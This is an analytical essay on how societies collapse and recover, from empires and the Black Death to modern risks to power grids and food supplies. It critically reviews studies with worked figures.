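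Here *r* sets the pace of expansion and *t* is the number of years since the empire's peak (negative before the peak). The term exp(*αt*) represents the cost of governing and defending the territory, which grows by a constant percentage every year and equals 1 at the peak. After the peak, this cost exceeds the gains from expansion, as in Tainter's argument.

For Britain, Roman and colleagues estimate *α* at about 7 per cent a year. At that value, the empire would be growing at about three-quarters of the rate *r* twenty years before its peak, and shrinking at about three times *r* twenty years after it. To check that *α* measures a real burden, they looked at the Colonial Service, which grew from about 1,000 overseas officers in 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954, or 5 to 7 per cent a year. For Nazi Germany they used the square root of GDP, which grew by about 3 per cent a year. But a growing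 economy would normally make a state stronger, so growth at the right speed is weak evidence that something caused the decline.

The curves are smooth partly because of how Roman and colleagues prepared the data. They removed abrupt changes, such as Portugal's loss of 90 per cent of its territory between 1820 and 1822, as probable quirks of record-keeping. But Portugal did lose Brazil, which became independent in 1822. They also extended the series for Qing China with the area of Taiwan in 1949 and 1979, because the Republic of China's government had moved there. The series therefore records a change of rulers on the mainland as China losing almost all its land.

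Ciliberti's larger sample doesn't show a general pattern of decline. Ciliberti measured an empire's size by the number of modern countries it covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their maximum size and stayed there until they ended. Only the longer-lived ones shrank noticeably, over roughly the last fifth of their existence. Even where Roman's equation fits well, it describes the loss of provinces, and Britain, France and Portugal all lost their empires without losing their industry or their food supply.

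### Population losses in prehistory

Population counts are closer to what matters in a collapse than dates or borders. For prehistory, the nearest substitute for such counts is the set of 154 downturns that Riris and colleagues measured with radiocarbon dates. On their two scores, a population that starts at 100, falls to 60 and ends at 90 gets 0.43 for resistance (1 − 80/140) and 0.60 for recovery (80/50 − 1).

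Riris and colleagues report that activity fell by more than 50 per cent in only about a third of the downturns (53 of 154). That count may be too high, because they refer to resistance values, and a resistance of 0.5 corresponds to a fall of only one-third. If they counted scores below 0.5, the 53 could include downturns in which activity fell by between a third and a half. Either way, most downturns were far milder than the Maya case, though they typically lasted about a century. The cause of 65 of them is unknown.

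Their main finding is that populations with frequent downturns shrank less during each one and recovered better. The frequency of downturns accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in resistance and 29 per cent of the variation in recovery. Farmers and herders had downturns more often than foragers and, by this reasoning, became better at coping with them. Riris and colleagues speculate that people learned about their land during hard times and strengthened the networks through which they shared knowledge. If so, a society that has gone a long time without a serious shock may be less prepared than it looks.

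The measure of frequency makes this finding much less secure. It divides each downturn's number in the region's sequence by that downturn's own length. A region's fifth downturn counts as 100 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years, but as only 10 if it lasted 500, even though four downturns came before it in both cases. Short downturns therefore score as frequent, and they also leave less time for a population to fall, so they would tend to show smaller losses even if nobody had learned anything. A fairer test would count the downturns in a fixed period before each new one.

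Riris and colleagues also left out regions where earlier studies had found no downturns. Populations that never suffered a measurable decline may have been the most resistant, and including them could weaken or reverse the link between frequent downturns and resilience. In addition, people had to survive one downturn to go through the next, so the later downturns in a sequence come only from places that were not abandoned for good.

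The number of radiocarbon dates depends on where archaeologists dig and what survives in the soil, as well as on population size. Riris and colleagues reduced the effect of uneven digging by pooling dates from the same site that fell within 50 years of each other, so that a single well-funded excavation would not look like a population boom. They could not tell whether a population fell because people died or because they moved away. Each date is also uncertain by decades or more, which makes a short, deep crash look longer and shallower.

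In this study, a downturn means that activity was significantly below the growth the researchers expected, so a population can be larger at the end of a downturn than at the start. But the recovery formula treats a gain above the starting level like a shortfall. A population that falls from 100 to 60 and ends at 150 scores −0.11, lower than one that never recovers, which scores 0. In the Caribbean, Korea and central China, 39 per cent of the downturns had negative scores for this reason. Riris and colleagues recognise that these populations recovered faster than usual, so the low averages for those regions are a sign of success.

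### How past crises ended

Turchin, the historian Daniel Hoyer and others built a database, CrisisDB, to record what crises did to the people who lived through them. *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025) describes its 168 cases, which run from prehistory to the industrial age. For each case, the database records consequences such as wars and epidemics, and reforms such as new constitutions.

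They found that the consequences of crises were uncorrelated with one another and largely unpredictable, and concluded that there was no typical crisis. Knowing that a society had a civil war, for instance, would not help predict whether it also had an epidemic. An earlier version of the study found no sign that crises had become milder over the millennia. It found only a slight tendency for them to be worse in the second half of a polity's life, which weakly supports the idea that states grow fragile with age.

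*Flattening the curve on societal crisis* (Hoyer, Francois and colleagues, 2026) measures the severity of a crisis by counting how many of 15 possible outcomes occurred. If these outcomes were independent and each had a one-in-three chance, an average crisis would bring five of them, and only about one crisis in 3,500 would bring twelve or more. Failures in industrial systems can be correlated, so this calculation offers little reassurance about them.

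Hoyer and colleagues write that the vast majority of the 168 cases resulted in massive loss of life, the failure of critical institutions, civil war or complete collapse. This grouping combines collapse with civil wars that the state survived, so it doesn't show how often crises led to collapse. It also can't be used to estimate the odds for a society under strain today, because the database contains only societies that had a crisis. A country whose leaders settled a dispute before it turned violent is less likely to be included.

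Hoyer and colleagues are most interested in the rare exceptions. They studied four societies that came through with relatively mild consequences, including England from 1819, where the Chartists and other protesters demanded political rights, and the United States in the early twentieth century. In both, wages lagged far behind the wealth of the elite and protests spread. Governments then protected workers and raised more revenue, and part of the elite accepted the cost. Parliament extended the vote in 1832 and 1867, and Britain's debt stopped growing. American industrialists including J. P. Morgan backed safety rules, wage guarantees and collective bargaining.

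These cases show that a society with Turchin's warning signs can avoid a breakdown. They are weaker evidence that reform was the reason, because Hoyer and colleagues chose them for having ended well, and we would need to know how many governments tried similar reforms and fell anyway. Both countries were also industrialising, which gave them growing economies to tax. *Navigating polycrisis* (Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) argues more broadly that the damage from floods, droughts and other environmental shocks varies greatly with a society's political and economic institutions. This agrees with Sabin Roman's point that a shock alone rarely explains a collapse.

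For contrast, Hoyer and colleagues describe fourteenth-century Egypt, where floods and plague struck while the Mamluk rulers spent heavily on monuments to themselves. Civil war followed, and a sultan was murdered. They write that the Mamluk empire collapsed not long after, but Mamluk sultans governed Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517. In 1382 one line of sultans ended and another took over the same state.

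## Recovery from plague, bombing and state failure

Egypt's sultanate survived the plague that reached Alexandria in 1347, as did nearly every government in Europe, where it killed perhaps two people in five. Historians know roughly how much each society lost to plague, bombing or state failure, so they can ask whether a loss of a given size is enough to cause a lasting collapse or whether something else must also go wrong.

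| Case | Loss | What kept working | Recovery | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe from 1347 | About 40% of the population | Governments, courts, farms | Up to 200 years for the average city, longer for some countries | Almost none |
| Mexico from 1519 | Roughly 80–90% of the native population in a century | Villages, maize farming, languages | Centuries for population; the native states never returned | None, and invaders took control |
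| Japan's bombed cities, 1945 | Almost half the buildings in 66 cities, and 300,000 lives | National administration, undamaged cities | 15–20 years | American food and aid, then foreign trade |
| Russia from 1991 | About 40% of output, and many early deaths | Power, heating, railways, schools | About 16 years for output, 20 for life expectancy | Loans, imported food, foreign buyers of oil and gas |
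| Somalia from 1991 | The central government, and about 300,000 lives in the first years | Herding, trade, customary courts | Partial | Food aid, money from Somalis abroad |

### The Black Death in Europe

Ships from the Black Sea brought the plague to Sicily in October 1347, and within about five years it had spread across most of Europe. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) reports an average death rate of 40 per cent in 274 places with usable records. The rate was about 55 per cent in England, but 20 to 35 per cent in Portugal, central Europe and the Low Countries.

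Such records are scarce outside western Europe and often come from towns, although most people lived in the countryside. *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity* (Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues, 2022) uses pollen from 261 lakes and wetlands to look for signs of mass death. Growing grain took so much labour that cereal pollen should have dropped wherever half the farmers died. Forest spread over abandoned fields in central Italy, but farmers in Poland grew more grain in the century after the plague than in the century before. Izdebski and his colleagues conclude that the plague devastated some regions and barely touched others. Pollen is an indirect measure of deaths, since settlers can replace the dead, and Poles were clearing new land at the time. Still, the results make a continent-wide death rate of 50 per cent hard to believe.

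The first years after the Black Death struck were chaotic. Crops rotted in the fields, and real wages in England fell by about 20 per cent in two years as prices soared. Many people blamed Jews for the disease, and about half of Europe's Jewish communities were massacred or expelled. Yet governments continued to function. In 1349 England's rulers capped wages, which held down pay for most of the 1350s. By 1355 England and France had resumed the Hundred Years War.

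Wages then rose for about a century, because the plague had killed workers but left their fields, tools and buildings intact. How much the survivors gain from this depends on the share of income that comes from land and other natural resources, *φ*. If the population falls from *L*₀ to *L*₁, a formula that Jedwab and colleagues apply to the plague gives

income per person afterwards / income per person before = (1 − *φ* + *φ*√(*L*₀ / *L*₁))².

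This version assumes that labour and equipment can replace land fairly easily. For a loss of 40 per cent, income per person rises by about 48 per cent if *φ* is 75 per cent, which might be realistic for a medieval economy, but by only 3 per cent if *φ* is 5 per cent. A modern industrial country gets far less of its income from land, so it couldn't expect much of a gain.

The formula also leaves out the damage to trade. With fewer customers, people specialise less and produce less, as farmers did after the fall of Rome. In Spain, which had plenty of land and few people even before the plague, this damage seems to have outweighed the gain, and income per person fell. An industrial economy depends much more on specialists than medieval Spain did.

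Diets in England probably improved after the Black Death. *Childhood nutritional stress and later-life health outcomes in medieval England* (DeWitte, Beaumont and colleagues, 2025) analysed teeth from 275 people who lived between about 1000 and 1540. Teeth form in layers during childhood. When children starve, their bodies break down fat and muscle, which changes the mix of carbon and nitrogen isotopes in the layer that is forming. These signs of childhood hunger became more common before the Black Death and less common after it. Famines also became rarer across Europe for about two centuries, perhaps partly because there were fewer people to feed.

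Populations recovered slowly, as they had after many prehistoric downturns. *Pandemics and cities* reports that cities regained their earlier populations within two centuries on average, but mainly by attracting migrants. More than 1,300 English villages disappeared between 1350 and 1500, and England had about 3 million people in 1500, down from 5 million in 1300.

The plague changed institutions without destroying them, and the changes differed between regions. About half of English people were serfs in 1300, but only a few thousand were by 1500, because workers were scarce and could leave for a lord who offered better terms. Workers in eastern Europe had fewer towns to escape to, and lords there later imposed serfdom or made it harsher. The number of independent states in Europe fell from at least 154 in 1300 to 127 in 1500, as stronger governments absorbed weaker ones. Jedwab and colleagues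 find more of this consolidation where more people had died. However, the link is much stronger by 1700 than by 1500, and other causes could have contributed over that time.

### Repeated shocks in Egypt and Mexico

Egypt's government survived too, but its economy did much worse. Borsch (2014) attributes this to the irrigation system in *Plague Depopulation and Irrigation Decay in Medieval Egypt*. European farmers relied on rain, so when their neighbours died they could abandon the poorest fields and live better on the rest. Farming in Egypt depended on dykes and canals, which needed about the same upkeep however many people used them.

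Suppose a canal network needs 100 workers a year, a tenth of the labour force in a district of 1,000 workers. If 600 die, it needs a quarter of the survivors. They may then neglect the canals, which lowers the harvest and drives more people away. According to Jedwab and colleagues, some ruined farmers turned to banditry, which made repairs even harder.

Plague also kept returning to Egypt, which had some 28 outbreaks between 1349 and 1517. Those of 1430 and 1460 killed about 90,000 and 70,000 people in Cairo alone. But plague returned to Europe for centuries as well, so repeated outbreaks can't be the whole explanation. Real wages in Cairo fell in the century after the plague, which fits Borsch's account fairly well. The chronicler al-Maqrizi complained that workers had become expensive, but real wages could still have fallen if prices rose faster than pay.

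Borsch's argument matters for industrial civilisation because power grids, railways and water mains also have large fixed costs. A country that lost half its people would still need most of its lines and pipes, unless the survivors moved closer together.

In Mexico, epidemics coincided with conquest. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with a few hundred Spaniards, and smallpox followed in 1520. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* gives a population of 25 million before the conquest and 5 to 8 million deaths within six months. That is a fifth to a third of the population, probably a smaller share than the Black Death killed in England. The Aztec Empire still fell in 1521, unlike the English monarchy, which survived the plague.

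The obvious difference is that the Aztecs had an enemy army at their capital. Smallpox killed their ruler Cuitláhuac, but also Maxixcatzin, a ruler of Tlaxcala, the native state whose warriors fought beside the Spaniards. The disease weakened both sides, so it doesn't by itself explain which won.

Worse epidemics came in 1545 and 1576. In *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (2002), Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues estimate that these two killed another 7 to 17 million people. They suspect a native fever carried by rodents, and tree rings show that both epidemics struck during extreme droughts. The highest estimates for the three epidemics add up to 25 million, the entire starting population, so they can't all be right unless births replaced many of the dead. Many historians think a starting population of 25 million is too high. If it is correct, Mexico did not regain that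 population until about 1950.

The timing of the losses made recovery much harder. A population that loses 30 per cent and then grows by 0.5 per cent a year needs 71 years to recover. If it loses another 30 per cent after 25 years, and 30 per cent again 31 years after that, as the dates in Mexico suggest, 45 per cent of the original number remain after the third loss.

Researchers disagree about how much of the depopulation of the Americas was due to disease alone. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* describes two views. The more widely accepted view is that native people had little resistance to diseases they had never been exposed to. The other is that disease was one cause among several, including war, killings, lost infrastructure and falling birth rates. The Black Death gives the second view some support. Europeans in 1347 had not been exposed to plague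 for centuries either, but they kept their land and governments, and their numbers eventually recovered. The comparison is imperfect because several new diseases reached the Americas within a few decades.

Native villagers in Mexico went on growing maize and speaking their own languages, often under their own local officials. But their states were gone, and Spanish landowners and officials took much of their labour. War and plague also combined in Normandy, where the population fell catastrophically between 1348 and 1360. The historian Guy Bois could not tell how much of the loss each had caused.

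### Japan's bombed cities

American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities in the Second World War, mostly in its last five months. They destroyed almost half of the cities' buildings, 2.2 million in all, and two-thirds of their productive capacity. One raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed at least 80,000 people. The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima that August may have killed as many, which would be more than a fifth of the city's population.

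In 2002 the economists Davis and Weinstein studied what happened next in 303 cities. They measured each city's share of Japan's population and estimated how much of the wartime change lasted. In simplified form, their equation is

growth from 1947 to 1960 = constant + (*ρ* − 1) × growth from 1940 to 1947 + other influences.

Here *ρ* is the share of the shock that persists. A city that shrank in the war never regains its place if *ρ* is 1, and regains it fully if *ρ* is 0. Wartime growth also reflected trends unrelated to the bombing, so Davis and Weinstein used deaths and destroyed buildings per resident to isolate its effect.

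Their estimate of *ρ* − 1 was −1.05, which implies a full recovery by 1960. When they allowed for each city's growth before the war, the estimate was −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965. The typical city had therefore made up about three-quarters of its lost growth after 15 years and all of it after 20. Even Hiroshima and Nagasaki returned to their earlier trends, although Hiroshima took a little longer than most.

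Recovery was not limited to population. *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (Davis and Weinstein, 2004) reports that bombed cities typically regained even the specific industries they had before. But recovery was not complete everywhere. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* links the bombing of Tokyo to modest social and economic disadvantages that lasted for decades.

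Davis and Weinstein think cities recovered mainly because their harbours, rivers and plains still made them good places to live. Yamagishi (2023) gives a different explanation for central Hiroshima, which regained its population density within five years although its location had no great natural advantages. In Yamagishi's model, the centre could recover only if people benefited from being near one another and expected it to recover. After a larger disaster, expectations could instead prevent recovery, because few people would risk rebuilding a shop in a city that everyone expected to stay empty.

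These results are weaker evidence about collapse than they seem. In the 144 cities with recorded casualties, only about 1 per cent of residents died on average, so most of the lost population had fled and could return. Davis and Weinstein also measure each city's population relative to the total. If ten cities of equal size each lost half their people, each would still have a tenth of the total, and the method would record no shock. It can show that bombed cities caught up with the rest of Japan, but not that the country as a whole recovered, although it did, partly for other reasons.

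About 80 per cent of the cities in the study were virtually untouched, including Kyoto and Sapporo. They could supply goods, shelter refugees and train workers while the others rebuilt.

### Russia and Somalia after 1991

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, and its fifteen republics lost their common government and the planning system that had connected their factories. Russia's output fell by about 40 per cent between 1990 and 1998 and did not return to its 1990 level until about 2007. Life expectancy for men dropped from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994. Heavy drinking caused many of the extra deaths, and an anti-alcohol campaign in the 1980s had probably only postponed some of them.

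Basic services held up much better than output. Russia generated about three-quarters as much electricity in 1998 as in 1990, and trains, schools and district heating continued to run. Engineers and teachers often worked for months without pay, and families grew potatoes on garden plots. The new Russian government also took over Soviet ministries with their staff and buildings. This was a state termination and a very deep depression, but not a collapse. Civil wars made conditions worse in Georgia and Tajikistan, and people in the Georgian capital had only a few hours of electricity a day for much of the 1990s.

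Somalia lost its central government in January 1991, when rebels overthrew the dictator Siad Barre. Civil war and drought then killed about 300,000 people. *Better off stateless* (Leeson 2007) nevertheless argues that most Somalis were eventually better off without the state. Leeson compared 18 indicators from Barre's last years with figures from 2000 to 2005, and 14 had improved.

| Indicator | 1985–1990 | 2000–2005 |
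|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 46.0 | 48.5 |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 152 | 115 |
| People in extreme poverty | 60% | 43% |
| Telephones per 1,000 people | 1.9 | 14.9 |
| Adult literacy | 24% | 19% |
| School enrolment | 12.9% | 7.5% |
| Income per person (adjusted for prices) | $836 | $600 |

Leeson considers the fall in income misleading, because Barre's officials exaggerated production and spent heavily on weapons they used against Somalis. He plausibly attributes the progress to the end of Barre's rule. Barre had seized land, controlled trade and made criticism a capital offence. Once he was gone, herders could sell their cattle freely, and the value of official cattle exports to Kenya more than doubled between 1991 and 2000.

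Powell, Ford and Nowrasteh compared Somalia with other African countries and also found that its relative performance improved without a state, though they warn in *Somalia after state collapse* that the data need "extreme caution". Some of Leeson's figures look wrong. For example, he reports that the share of babies with a low birth weight fell from 16 per cent to 0.3 per cent, which would be far lower than in any rich country.

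The comparison also skips the war and famine of 1991 and 1992, as Leeson acknowledges, so the people who died then are missing from the later averages. It includes Somaliland and Puntland, two northern regions that had formed their own governments. Leeson considers those governments too weak to explain the national improvement, but he had too little regional data to be sure.

Comparing Somalia with Ethiopia is a better test of whether Somalis gained from having no government or merely from losing a terrible one. Rebels also overthrew Ethiopia's dictatorship in 1991, but they formed a new government. By Leeson's own figures, infant mortality fell by 28.5 per cent in Ethiopia and 24.4 per cent in Somalia, and life expectancy rose by 9 per cent in Ethiopia and 5.4 per cent in Somalia. Ethiopia also improved sanitation far more, though its access to clean water fell slightly. This suggests that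 Somalis gained more from losing Barre's government than from having no state.

Somalia, a poor country, lost its central government for years, and most of its people survived. Many herded animals or farmed, and clans settled disputes through customary law. People also relied on food aid and on money from relatives abroad. In 2011, when drought returned and militants kept many aid agencies out of the south, a famine killed roughly a quarter of a million people.

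### Help from outside

None of these societies lost most of its people and most of its equipment at the same time. The Black Death killed people but left the ploughs and mills. Bombing wrecked factories, but the great majority of Japanese workers survived to rebuild them. Russia and Somalia lost their governments but kept most of their people. Hiroshima came closest to losing both at once, but it was one city in a country of more than 70 million people.

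All three modern cases also had an intact world around them, though this doesn't mean that foreign governments paid for the recovery. The worst-hit Japanese cities grew by 55 to 96 per cent between 1947 and 1960, and Davis and Weinstein found that reconstruction money accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth. But their figure excludes most food aid, because that aid did not target particular cities. It also leaves out the benefit of being able to buy cotton, oil and machinery from countries that still produced them. Russia sold oil and gas abroad and imported food and medicine. Somalia's new telephone companies bought their equipment from foreign factories.

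The help available to each failed region shrinks quickly as a disaster spreads. Suppose there are ten equal regions, and each intact one can spare 5 per cent of its output. If one region fails, the other nine can together give it 45 per cent of what it used to produce. If five fail, each receives 5 per cent. If nine fail, each receives about 0.6 per cent, even if transport still works.

Data from the Black Death hint at this effect. Jedwab and colleagues found that a city where 10 per cent of people had died was still 8.7 per cent smaller in 1400. For whole states, the same death rate went with a loss of 13 to 15 per cent. A city could attract migrants from its neighbours, but that was much harder when the neighbours had lost people too.

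Europe still recovered with almost no outside help, which is the best evidence that societies can sometimes recover without it. But its villages fed themselves and made most of their own tools. A modern farmer may inherit a working tractor but have no way to replace its fuel or electronic parts.

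## How modern food and energy supplies could fail

A modern harvest depends on many industrial products besides the tractor. Farmers in rich countries buy nitrogen fertiliser, pesticides and new seed every year, and in dry regions they need electricity or diesel to pump water. Dryers and mills then process the crop, and trucks and ships carry it to people who may live on another continent.

### What farms and cities need

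Crops take nitrogen from the soil, and farmers have to replace it. Factories combine nitrogen from the air with hydrogen, usually extracted from natural gas, to make ammonia, which they turn into urea and other nitrogen fertilisers. Erisman and colleagues estimated in 2008 that nearly half of the world's people eat food grown with these fertilisers.

Fewer people would starve in the first year without synthetic fertiliser than depend on it for food, because fertile soils hold a reserve of nutrients and farmers can spread manure. In April 2021 Sri Lanka's government banned imports of synthetic fertiliser and pesticides. The next main rice harvest fell by roughly a third, although the government had lifted the ban by then. Sri Lanka could import rice to make up some of the shortfall, which would not be possible if every country lost its fertiliser at once.

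A long power cut would stop many services that do not obviously depend on electricity. A filling station with full tanks cannot sell fuel if its pumps have no power. Card payments, electric trains and traffic lights fail at once, and mobile phone masts fail after a few hours, when their batteries run out. Water towers supply the taps until they are empty, and refilling them takes pumps that need power. Hospitals have generators, but these soon need more diesel. Repair crews also need fuel and telephones, so a cut becomes harder to end the longer it lasts.

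A failure in the gas supply can also cause a failure in the electricity supply, and vice versa. In February 2021 a freeze in Texas shut down gas wells and power stations. Grid operators cut off customers to balance supply and demand, including some gas facilities that supplied the power stations. The operators later said the whole grid had been less than five minutes from a blackout.

### Restarting a dead grid

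At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Voltage on the Spanish grid had risen too high, and generators disconnected automatically to prevent damage. This raised the voltage further, so more generators disconnected, and the grid failed within seconds.

Engineers could not simply switch everything back on. Most power stations need electricity from outside to run their own pumps, fans and controls. A few, such as some hydroelectric plants, can start alone, which engineers call a black start. Engineers use them to send power to larger stations, then reconnect towns as output grows. Output has to match demand from second to second. If demand is too high, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current drops below the normal 50 cycles a second (50 hertz):

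fall in hertz per second = 50 × *D* / (2 × *H* × *S*).

Here *D* is the excess demand and *S* is the capacity of the running generators. *H* is the number of seconds for which the energy in their spinning parts could supply full output, typically about four. On a national grid with 25,000 megawatts running, connecting a town that draws 50 megawatts lowers the frequency by about 0.01 hertz a second until the generators respond. On a newly started grid of 500 megawatts, connecting the same town lowers it by 0.6 hertz a second. European grids start disconnecting customers automatically at 49 hertz, so generators on the smaller grid have less than two seconds to respond. Engineers therefore reconnect people in small blocks. After a long cut, even a small block can draw more than usual, because every refrigerator and heater starts at once.

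Spain received power from France and Morocco while it restarted its own hydroelectric plants. Portugal restarted its grid from two of its own power stations. Power was back in nearly all of Portugal by about midnight and in nearly all of Spain by early morning. But conditions favoured a quick recovery, because the blackout had done little physical damage, staff could get to work, and the neighbouring countries still had power.

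Recovery would take far longer if an event destroyed large transformers, which manufacturers often build for a particular site. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) reports that replacements take 12 to 24 months to make. The paper lists four events that might disable grids worldwide: nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse damages electronics; an extreme solar storm; coordinated cyberattacks; and a pandemic so deadly that key workers stay at home.

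Engineers disagree about how much a solar storm would destroy. The body that sets reliability standards for North American grids concluded in 2012 that the most likely result was a voltage collapse, which would leave most transformers intact. A storm in March 1989 blacked out Quebec for about nine hours. A global collapse of industrial civilisation would require outages lasting months or years in most countries, and no event since people began building grids has come close to that.

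### Harvests without industry

Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how a worldwide loss of electricity would affect yields of wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which provide 57 per cent of the calories people eat. They divided the world's farmland into small squares and fitted a statistical model that relates yields to nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. They then reduced the inputs and recalculated the yields.

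Irrigation that needs powered pumps stops immediately. In the first year, farmers use up existing stocks of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides. The world's diesel stocks would run farm machinery for about 16 months if nobody else used any, but surplus fertiliser covers only about a tenth of normal use. From the second year, farmers have none of these. They plough with cattle, whose manure supplies about 8 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, while many wheat farmers in Europe now apply well over 100.

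| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss once stocks are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Africa loses the least, about 26 per cent on average over both phases, because many African farmers already use few industrial inputs. North America and Oceania lose the most, almost 48 per cent in the second phase, and a few places could lose up to 75 per cent.

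The real losses could be larger. The model assumes that some transport continues, and it leaves out improved seed varieties because there was no good global data on them. It also treats farms that have just lost their tractors like farms that have always used animals, although the former have no trained oxen or ox-drawn ploughs, and nobody who knows how to use them.

Moersdorf and colleagues compared the model's predictions with actual yields and counted every predicted increase as zero, which also exaggerates the losses. Suppose two fields with normal inputs each produce 5 tonnes, but the model predicts 4 for one and 6 for the other. Counting the increase as zero turns these errors into an average loss of 10 per cent. The model also predicts that rice yields would rise by more than 10 per cent without pesticides, probably because farmers spray most where pests are worst. These problems make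 the figures a rough guide at best.

Even if these estimates are right, two people in five would not necessarily starve, because people now get only part of the calories grown. Cassidy and colleagues calculated in 2013 that people eat 55 per cent of the calories in the world's crops directly. Another 36 per cent feeds animals, which return about an eighth of it as meat, milk and eggs, so people get about 59 of every 100 calories grown. The average second-phase loss for the four crops is 43 per cent, which would leave 57. If other crops did no worse and people ate nearly everything themselves, they would have almost as much food as now. Moving the food from the fields to the cities without fuel would be the harder problem.

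### Famine after a nuclear war

A nuclear war could cut harvests even in countries that were not bombed. Soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere, where rain could not wash it out, and dim the sun for years. In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Xia and colleagues simulated how six possible wars would affect crops, livestock and fisheries.

| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
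|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

These totals assume that countries stop trading food, that farmers do not change what they plant, and that each country gives some people enough to live on and the rest nothing. They are more useful as a measure of the food shortage than as a forecast of deaths. ALLFED, Moersdorf's research group on emergency food supplies, says a nuclear war could cut world food production by up to about 90 per cent. This matches the loss in the worst years of the largest war that Xia and colleagues simulated.

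Researchers disagree most about the amount of soot. In 2018, Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated burning cities and found that little soot rose high enough to stay aloft for years. Critics replied that the simulation included too little fuel. In 2025, the US National Academies reviewed the whole chain from explosions to hunger. They found large uncertainties about how much would burn and how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere, and called for better data and comparisons between models. The estimate of five billion deaths therefore depends on a soot figure that researchers have not settled.

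Newer crop research supports the claim that so much soot would ruin harvests. Shi and colleagues (2025) simulated maize at more than 38,000 places and found that world production fell by 7 per cent in the smallest war and 80 per cent in the largest. Damage to the ozone layer would let in more ultraviolet light and could raise the loss to 87 per cent. Planting faster-maturing varieties would increase the harvest by about 10 per cent compared with no adaptation, but farmers would need to have the seed already.

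Trade would probably shrink just when importing countries needed it most. *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) modelled the trade network and found that many countries would lose 50 to 100 per cent of their food imports after a sudden loss of sunlight. Stocks would help for a while. At the end of a season, the world usually has enough cereals in store for three to four months of normal use. These would last about twice as long if people stopped feeding grain to animals and turning it into fuel, but about half the stock is in China.

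Researchers at ALLFED have proposed several emergency foods that need little or no sunlight, including sugar made from wood and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. They have also studied seaweed, which could grow in the dimmer light, and found that seaweed farms could produce the equivalent of 45 per cent of the world's food needs within 9 to 14 months. Seaweed contains so much iodine that people could eat only a limited amount, so most of it would be used for animal feed and fuel. These foods require ropes, boats, factories and power, so they would help a world that had less sunlight but still had industry. Moersdorf and colleagues expect traditional farming methods to be the main option if industry is lost.

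*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture (2025)* considers an extreme case in which there are no crops and no fishing but infrastructure is undamaged. It acknowledges that a disaster caused by war would also kill people and wreck infrastructure. A large nuclear war could block sunlight, disable power grids and halt trade at the same time, which would be much worse than studies of each loss alone suggest. Some people would probably survive even that, especially on islands in the southern hemisphere.

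### Climate change

The world food supply can usually cope with a bad harvest in one region because other regions have grain to sell. Climate change makes it more likely that several major producers will have bad harvests in the same year. Tigchelaar and colleagues (2018) studied the four largest maize exporters, which then supplied 87 per cent of the maize on the world market. They estimated that the chance of all four losing more than a tenth of their crop in the same year was close to zero at the time, but would rise to 7 per cent a year with 2°C of global warming and 86 per cent with 4°C.

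The second figure is less dramatic than it sounds because the study measures losses against recent harvests, and at 4°C average yields are so much lower that an ordinary year counts as a failure. The study also assumes that farmers keep growing the same varieties in the same fields, although they would have decades to switch crops or move north. They could not adapt as easily to a sudden heatwave. Kornhuber and colleagues (2023) found that climate and crop models underestimate how much yields fall when bends in the jet stream bring extreme weather to several regions at once.

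So far the damage has been serious but far from catastrophic. *From extreme weather to agricultural consequences with agentic AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the UN Food and Agriculture Organization that climate-related disasters cost farming $2.9 trillion between 1991 and 2023, or about $88 billion a year. Disasters of all kinds cost about 4 per cent of what agriculture adds to the world economy.

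In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp and ten other researchers argued that scientists had neglected the worst possible outcomes, such as famines and wars that trigger each other. Matthew Burgess and two colleagues replied that climate research already relied too heavily on an extreme emissions scenario that had become implausible. The two sides relied partly on different measures. Kemp's group cited a study of how often each level of warming appears in UN climate reports, which found that warming of 3°C or more received less attention than its probability justified. Burgess's group pointed to how often researchers use the extreme scenario, but researchers can use it constantly to calculate flood damage or crop yields without asking whether governments would survive the consequences.

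Kemp's group is therefore right about the gap in research, but that gap is not evidence that collapse is likely. No one has shown in detail how warming of 3°C would shut down most critical systems in most countries. Such warming could more plausibly make food crises more frequent and leave countries with fewer reserves when a war or an epidemic strikes. Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues (2025) argue that there is a serious chance of an unprecedented food shock this century, from climate change, war, volcanoes, pandemics or another cause, but a serious chance could mean 5 per cent or 50 per cent.

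### How supplies coped with three recent shocks

| Shock | What failed | What replaced it | Who bore most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid, 2020 | Slaughterhouses, restaurants, travel by seasonal farmworkers | Other plants, supermarket sales, government payments | People in poorer countries who lost their income |
| War in Ukraine, 2022 | Russian gas to Europe, grain shipments through the Black Sea | Liquefied gas, lower consumption, other grain exporters | Countries that Europe outbid for gas, poor food importers |
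| Iran war, 2026 | Oil, gas and fertiliser shipments from the Gulf | Stocks, other routes and suppliers, lower demand | Fuel buyers everywhere, farmers and food buyers in poor countries |

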